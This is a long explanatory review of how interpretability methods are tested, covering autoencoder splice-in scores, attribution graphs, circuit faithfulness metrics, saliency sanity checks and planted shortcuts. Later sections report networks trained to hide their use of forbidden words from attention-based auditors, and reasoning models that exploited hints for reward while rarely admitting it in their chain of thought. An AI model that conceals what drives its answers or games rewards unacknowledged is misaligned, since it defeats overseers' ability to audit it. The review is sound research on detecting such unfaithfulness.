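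A **transcoder** imitates a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. A **circuit** is a subset of the base model's own components and connections that supposedly does a particular task.

### The splice-in test

To test an autoencoder, an experimenter splices it into the base model, so that later layers receive x̂ instead of the real activations. The usual measure of the damage is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a typical procedure with three runs on the same held-out text: one with the model unaltered, one with the reconstruction spliced in, and one with zeros in place of the layer's activations. The score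 is the share of lost performance that the reconstruction recovers:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.3 and the loss with the layer's activations deleted is 8.0. The autoencoder recovers (8.0 − 3.3) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.7/5.0, or 94%.

That sounds nearly perfect, but it depends heavily on the 8.0. The later layers never encountered all-zero activations in training, so deletion does much more harm than the loss of information alone would. If the experimenter put in the layer's average activations over many texts, the loss might be only 4.0. Measured against that, the same autoencoder recovers (4.0 − 3.3) / (4.0 − 3.0), or 70%. And a "replacement" that always produced the average, whatever the text, would score 80% on the original test. (All these losses are invented.)

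A replacement that does well when compared with zeroing can still make a model much worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that splicing an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 avoided 98.2% of the rise in loss caused by zeroing the same activations. Yet the spliced model's loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reports the rise in loss directly, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 across nine models. The largest rise took Pythia-6.9B from 2.97 to 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the unaltered Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of the size.

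A good splice-in score doesn't show that the features mean anything, since a program that copied the activations would score 100%. Requiring that only a few features be active is meant to rule this out, on the theory that an autoencoder can reconstruct well from a few features only if it has found the ones the model uses. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient".

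### Do learned features beat random ones?

Korznikov's team tested that theory on artificial activations. They made vectors of 100 numbers by adding up features from a known list of 3,200, about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoders had an explained variance of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%.

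The autoencoders mostly found the common features. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so decent reconstruction is less surprising than it looks. But frequency can't explain the reconstruction in the other version of the experiment, where every feature was equally common. One autoencoder in that version reached an explained variance of about 0.67 despite finding only 3 of the 3,200 features.

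With a real language model, nobody has the true list. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with crippled ones in which some parts kept their random starting values, or stayed close to them. These are results for one layer of Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
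| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions frozen at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Activation patterns frozen at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and tests whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A language model also described each feature and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions were kept near random values.

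The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on every measure. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 probing and editing comparisons.

The causal editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Random directions scored 0.554, barely above that, while the trained autoencoder scored well above it. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so those scores can't be used to compare what the versions had learned.

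Despite its name, the "near random" baseline could also have learned a good deal during training. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows each one to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, such a direction can reach only about 0.31, but causal editing still scored 0.681, so the good results don't depend entirely on the looser limit.

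Probing is the worst of the tests at telling learned directions from random ones. Completely random directions scored 0.692, compared with 0.721 for learned ones and 0.50 for chance. With tens of thousands of features, some will track sentiment by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs", and they didn't test transcoders.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the base model instead, much as others had done to test heat maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random parameters. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions of the features predicted activations about as well as they did for trained models.

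Those descriptions can still be true, because a random network passes along information about which token it received, and a feature can respond to one particular word. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A feature's high interpretability score can therefore be accurate without being evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

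### Anthropic's replacement models

An autoencoder describes a layer's state but not how the model got from one state to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to explain those steps in Anthropic's models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Then they built a **replacement model**, in which the transcoder replaces all the MLPs and the attention heads run as usual.

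For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure. Using transcoders throughout the model is also much harder than using just one, because each layer's errors alter the input to the next, and the transcoders were trained only on the original's activations.

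A replacement model whose output differs from the original model's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention weights and some scaling factors fixed at the values they had in the original, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. If an MLP's output was 2.0 and the transcoder's was 1.7, the error term is 0.3. With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

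This exact match is not evidence of faithfulness. If the transcoder had output 0, the error term would have been 2.0 and the match would still have been exact. How much the error terms contribute is what matters, and the **attribution graph** shows this. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node directly adds to another, calculated as the first node's activation times a weight.

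The team scores a graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. If an output gets 80% of its input from a feature, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt, with error terms supplying the rest, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One graph that Anthropic presents as representative for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so error terms accounted for 39% of the influence on its output.

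Newer transcoders have scored higher than that graph, though on other models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for a new design.

### Checking the graph against the original model

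The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen's team test the graph by intervening on the original model. They change the strength of a feature, inject the changed contribution, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

One graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but changed the last digit to 8, as if adding 9 and 9, which fits the graph well. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The tests support the separation between the last-digit path and the others, but only partly support the account of how the last digit is computed.

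The broader checks also gave mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When the team made the same changes in the local replacement and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects in the local replacement became badly wrong.

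The checks on individual graphs were somewhat lenient. The team usually changed several related features at once, at whichever layers had the largest effect, and looked mainly at whether later features went up or down. They also held the attention weights fixed, so neither the graphs nor the checks cover what determines where the model attends, which can be the most interesting part. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

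### The same output by another route

Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can produce the same results as the part of the model it replaces, but by a different mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders may be especially prone to this because their features can skip steps in the original computation.

Suppose one MLP in the original model turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and a later one turns "Denmark" into "Danish". A transcoder could copy this with two features, one for each step. But a single "Copenhagen" feature could also supply both outputs, writing "Denmark" at the first layer and "Danish" at the second. Training rewards using few active features, so it tends to favour this shortcut. Both versions match every MLP output, so there are no errors to correct and completeness is perfect. But the shortcut's graph shows "Danish" coming directly from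 "Copenhagen". Erasing "Denmark" between the two layers exposes the difference, because the original then fails to produce "Danish" while the shortcut still produces it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The transcoders turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits while still matching the network's behaviour. Anthropic's own graphs may contain another example. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph much easier to read and loses little if the original model just repeats itself at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the merged graph is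 unfaithful if the model does something more at those layers, such as passing activity back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

### Circuit scores and the components left out

Circuit research avoids part of this problem by using the base model's own components instead of trained imitations. To test whether a circuit is enough for its task, an experimenter keeps the circuit running and switches off everything else. Components can be switched off in several ways, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the choice of method affects the measured faithfulness.

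Their main case is a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should continue with "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

score = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") / (the same difference in the full model)

A logit is the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability. Wang's team replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three different names, and got 87%. Miller's team changed one choice at a time. Using a single such sentence instead of an average lowered the score. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole components raised it. When they also kept to the word positions in the circuit's description, the median was well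 above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. Miller's team regards this last version as the fairest test of what Wang's team had claimed.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. In an invented example, the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. Dividing the totals gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125%. The average can also hide how badly a circuit fits individual prompts. For the real circuit, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

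Each way of switching off components sets the circuit a different task, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that circuit scores are meaningless. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, including any signal that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that signal as well as pick the right name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences preserves the signal, and the circuit only has to pick the name.

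They confirmed this in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training. In one, a connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys that information, so under this test the connection must be in the circuit. It can be left out if the test instead uses values from another input, because those contain the same information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models because they used the second kind of test, while the answer key was based on the first. When the answer key was based on the second kind too, none of the three methods made any mistakes.

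Later work has used several tests together. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* runs a small network on two inputs and copies internal values from one run to the other, either inside a candidate circuit or everywhere outside it. Several circuits scored perfectly when only the values inside the circuit were copied. Copying the values outside the circuit picked out a single best set of components, because it showed whether the rest of the network could also produce the behaviour. But different sets of connections between those components still tied on every score.

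### Swapping internal states between inputs

Copying values between runs can also test a claim about what the values mean. Suppose the claim is that a language model completes the sentence about John and Mary by first working out whether the giver is named first or second, and then choosing the other person. The experimenter can take the part of the model's state that holds the giver's position from a sentence where the giver is named second, and copy it into the run on the original sentence. The model should then act as if Mary were the giver and answer "John". The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts.

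This is a better test of mechanism than comparing outputs, because it tests predictions about intermediate steps. But the experimenter has to know where the model stores the variable, and it's rarely in a single neuron. So a program learns an alignment map, which translates the model's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between inputs, then translates the result back into activations.

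Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network's activations at each layer are different for every input, so they identify the input exactly.
2. At each layer, there are activations that lead to any given output.
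3. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore arrange for every swap to produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. These assumptions are fairly mild. However, the map can carry out the algorithm itself, so the network only has to turn the result into an output.

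The experiments went further than the proof, because alignment succeeded even when the network couldn't do the task. With a flexible map, alignment reached 100% accuracy on the task with names in language models with random parameters, so an experimenter could "find" the algorithm in a model that had never been trained. The team measured this on held-out examples, so the map hadn't just memorized the swaps it was trained on. But on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of the three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the most flexible map wasn't powerful enough.

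Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, were much more informative. On the name task, they came close to a perfect score only once the model had been fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues point out that using only linear maps assumes the model stores variables linearly, and they cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies, in effect, that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both stores non-linearly and uses in its computation. If that remains true, linear maps are a reasonable default, but a failed linear test could still mean either that the algorithm is absent or that the map is too simple.

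An experimenter who needs a more flexible map can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the map works as well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

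## Models altered so that the right explanation is known

Researchers used untrained networks to test heat maps before using them to expose over-flexible alignment maps. If an experimenter scrambles everything a model has learned, an explanation of the model should change. An experimenter can also alter the training data so that one word decides the label, then check whether an explanation ranks that word first. In both cases, the experimenter knows something about the right explanation in advance.

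### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps for image classifiers as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for an image with a trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the map again.
3. Continue towards the input, layer by layer, until every parameter is random. For Inception v3, a standard classifier of photographs, this took 17 stages.
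4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also scrambled one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

A map that stays the same whatever the parameters are can't depend on anything the network learned. By this standard, plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark regions of the image. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. This method computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

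For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the team measured similarity. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the explanation even when the gradient is noise. A bird's outline was still visible after several stages of scrambling. But the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once, and a rank correlation that took signs into account fell to zero.

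### Results that depend on the task or the measure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network uses it, and a random network may respond to it too, so a correct map could highlight the digit in both cases.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different information from a random one. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first kind of object. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another, they added shapes to handwritten digits, and the maps highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to name. Plain gradients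 did the same, so both methods passed. The evidence is mainly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. They don't show that its maps are accurate on ordinary photographs.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) reports that scrambling a model's parameters changed its saliency maps more for text than for images.

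Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure. The first is in the similarity measure, SSIM, which depends on how far two maps rise and fall together from pixel to pixel, so two maps of unrelated random noise score close to zero. The test counts this as the best result, and a method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

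The second fault is that scrambling from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder's team proved that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much as the stronger group to a randomly weighted unit, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, scrambling one late layer barely changed the outputs, so a faithful map should barely change either.

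Binder and colleagues also point out that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than gradients when they blurred the highlighted patches and measured the fall in the model's score. LRP divides the output among the inputs by working back through the layers. This comparison isn't decisive, because several of the team had helped to invent LRP and blurring gives the model unfamiliar inputs, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on it. They conclude that scrambling the parameters can show whether a map responds to them at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that do respond.

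### Revised tests, and what a pass is worth

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two ways to fix the test. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and scrambles the model's layers starting from the input. The averaging removes much of the noise that had improved gradients' scores, and those scores got worse.

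The other version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the values in each map into bins and calculates their entropy ξ, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the experimenter scrambles the whole network:

score = (ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

If entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A method that always returns noise scores low because its entropy starts high. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 result, but random maps still didn't always rank last.

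Hedström's team then evaluated the tests by checking whether their scores stayed stable under tiny changes to the input or model and changed under disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test averages 0.61 over the 16 combinations of data, network and methods they report. The noise-averaging version averages 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65, so the repairs helped only a little.

All the explanation methods they tested changed to some extent when the network did, so a pass is weak evidence. A pass would be weak evidence even if fewer methods passed, because a map can depend on the model and still be wrong. Suppose a method calculated the correct importance of each word in the Finch line, then moved every number one word to the right and the last number to the front. The shifted map would change exactly as much as the correct one when the parameters changed, so a rank correlation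 would give both the same score. The entropy test would also give them the same score, since it ignores where the values are.

Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, and it is necessary only if the scrambling changes what the model uses, as the lake and ResNet-34 examples show.

### A planted word that decides the label

Planting a rule gives a more specific answer key. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to three collections of texts: short film-review sentences, long IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of rule:

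- **single token**: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **token in context**: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **ordered pair**: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

To make each new example, they took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled it by the rule, regardless of its content. These examples increased the size of each dataset by 20%. For the rules with two tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token wouldn't be a reliable clue.

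They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts that all contained a planted rule, each of these models was right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

Finally, they measured precision, the share of an explanation's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the rule (the top one for single tokens, and the top two for the other rules). These are some results for IMDb:

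| Explanation and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length, recurrent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input, recurrent | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, recurrent | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Every method was perfect on the recurrent model with one planted token, but precision fell as low as 0.35 with two. Gradient length was the best choice for BERT and one of the worst for the recurrent model.

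The way a word's gradient is turned into a score also mattered. The gradient has one number for each number in the word's vector, and gradient length is the length of the gradient treated as a vector. Averaging the numbers instead cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

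The check on the models doesn't show whether they used both tokens in the two-token rules. Every text in the test had the complete rule, so a model could have scored 100% on the ordered pair by detecting which token came first, without using the other. A precision of 0.5 would then be the correct result. But gradient × input found 81% of the rule's tokens in the same recurrent model, so the model probably responded to both. Testing the models on texts with only one of the two tokens would have shown whether they did.

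### Planted marks in photographs

A model doesn't necessarily use a planted clue, even one that perfectly predicts the label. An earlier benchmark used photographs whose backgrounds perfectly matched the label, dog or bird, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate when given only the animal.

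To solve this problem, they made the original content useless by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it, so a classifier could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the area that the alteration affects. In unaltered photographs, it should fall where the alteration would have been, because a network can also use the absence of the alteration.

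None of the five methods met this standard consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in the right area. That area covered 40% of the picture, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. A user could therefore be misled about why the network gave a negative verdict.

Zhou's team also tested attention in a recurrent model. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, but across 11 training runs the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. As with other recurrent models, this is stronger evidence against using attention weights to identify important words than against using them to describe the attention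 step itself.

An explanation that highlights a watermark can also be misleading. In a well-known 2019 case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that LRP had exposed the model's shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. It used three training sets: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with a watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and one without watermarks.

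The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or seen it equally often on both animals.

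Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence affects attributions much more than what a model has learned does. Their results are good evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut, but they don't prove that the highlighting was unfaithful. Networks that never saw a watermark in training had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had watermarks, so the watermarks did affect their outputs, and a faithful map might have to highlight them.

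The team also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The photographs looked the same and accuracy was similar, but some methods, including Gradient SHAP, gave the watermarked area less importance than before the team added the watermark. This result is harder to defend, though it arises perhaps partly because such methods often compare a picture with an all-zero one, which is black under one code and white under the other.

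### Networks trained to hide what they use

Planted rules test whether an explanation finds a clue that nobody tried to hide. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They listed the forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − A)

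A is the total attention on forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if A is 0.5 and 0.01 if A is 0.01. This penalty targets particular words, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary moves attention away from a base model's weights in general.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The team removed most female surgeons and most male physicians from the data so that gender became a useful clue, then forbade words such as "she" and "Mr". In a second task, pronouns determined the label. The third added an unrelated sentence to each film review and forbade the review itself. In the fourth, a network predicted admission to graduate school from reference letters, and the forbidden words gave the student's rank and percentile. These are the results for a recurrent model:

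| Task | Accuracy without forbidden words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on forbidden words | Accuracy with penalty (λ = 1) | Attention on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.01% |
| Film reviews | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
| Reference letters | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 74.2% | under 0.01% |

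On the first two tasks, the penalized network was far too accurate to have ignored the forbidden words. On film reviews, the manipulation worked only partly, although BERT kept its accuracy of about 91%. On the letters, the penalized recurrent model did no better than one without the forbidden words, so its low attention to them may have correctly reflected how little it used them.

To find out how the networks did this, the team set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero after training. The recurrent model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model without an encoder fell to about 50%. It had been relying on the pronouns despite their tiny weights, which it offset by enlarging the pronouns' vectors. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a word with a score of 300 contributes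 as much as a weight of 0.5 on a word with a score of 6.

Three graduate students then looked at predictions from the surgeon task with the attended words highlighted, 50 for each of three models. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students said whether gender had influenced each prediction, and afterwards rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the model, from 1 to 4:

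| Attention shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

Neither altered model's map showed the influence of gender, but only the penalized model's map looked trustworthy. The adversary's weight usually fell entirely on one uninformative word, while the penalized model's map still highlighted words such as "medicine". Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead auditors, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

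The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training makes attention this misleading. An auditor who suspects a particular word can test it without relying on attention, for example by changing "Ms" to "Mr" and comparing the outputs. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, heat maps are supposed to help find clues that nobody thought to check.

### From planted rules to learned ones

A method that finds "#0" may still miss the rules that models learn from ordinary data. Planted rules are usually simple and perfectly reliable, and Bastings and colleagues used tokens that had no other role in the data. A model's own rules may be vague, apply only sometimes, or combine dozens of weak clues. The results for two-token rules strengthen this objection. If a method's success doesn't carry over from one planted token to two, or from a recurrent model to BERT, there is little reason to expect it to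 carry over to rules of an unknown kind.

Making the task more natural weakens the test, because the right explanation is known less precisely. Zhou's team varied r, the probability that a photograph keeps its original label. They calculated that, for a perfect classifier, the altered area's Shapley share of the accuracy must be at least 1.5 − r. The area must therefore get all the credit when the labels are random (r = 0.5), but any share from 50% to 100% is acceptable when every photograph keeps its original label (r = 1). In that case, the test can catch only large errors. Most of the methods still failed to follow the expected range.

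Users of a real model also don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading signals and tested whether three kinds of explanation helped a user who didn't know what the signal was. They were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be effective, and proposes a score for comparing different types. Both studies compare explanations of models with and without the signal, but a developer who has trained one model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

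One reply to the objection is that a method's failures on altered models generalize to ordinary models better than its successes do. If a method misses a rule that completely determines the label, its users need a specific reason to trust it to find a subtler one. The method might handle real words better than invented tokens, for example, but its defenders would have to show that.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest a "dry run" before explaining a real model: the developer trains a similar model that must use a known clue, and tests the explanation method on it. A hospital worried about timestamps on X-rays could plant timestamps in its own images and train the type of network it already uses. Success would then have to carry over only from planted timestamps to real ones. This works only for clues the developer has thought of.

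Rules that models learned without anyone planting them would provide a more direct test. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of an IMDb review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". An experimenter can confirm this for a particular review by changing the 3 to a 9 and seeing whether the prediction flips, then check whether the explanation ranks the rating first. A collection of such cases would still favour rules that are easy to notice, because someone has to discover each rule before using it as a test.

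## Testing explanations written in words

A separate program produces a heat map, but a language model writes its own explanations. These explanations don't give each word a score that an experimenter could compare with the effect of deleting it, so the experimenter has to decide what "positive, because the writer admires the acting" implies about other reviews. Editing the input can also change both the answer and the explanation, so the experimenter can compare the two.

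When a model gives its reasons after its answer, an experimenter can test only whether they accurately describe what the model used. When it writes a chain of thought before answering, the experimenter can also test whether the answer depended on the text. An answer can depend on the text even if the text is a poor account of why the model chose that answer. For example, a model might lean towards option B because of a hint, write a weak chemistry argument for B, and then rely on that argument.

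In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by damaging that chain of thought. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes four versions of the test: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, rewording the beginning, and replacing all of it with dots. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model apparently wasn't relying on that step. But the test assumes that the model needs its written reasoning. Lanham's team found that the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly, so the model could often have worked out the same answer from the question alone.

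### Planting a hint

To test whether the text is accurate, researchers most often plant a hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this cue test in 2023, and it works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to B.
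4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint, and report the share that do.

Only the hint changed, so the switch is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer. Besides suggesting answers, Turpin's team gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

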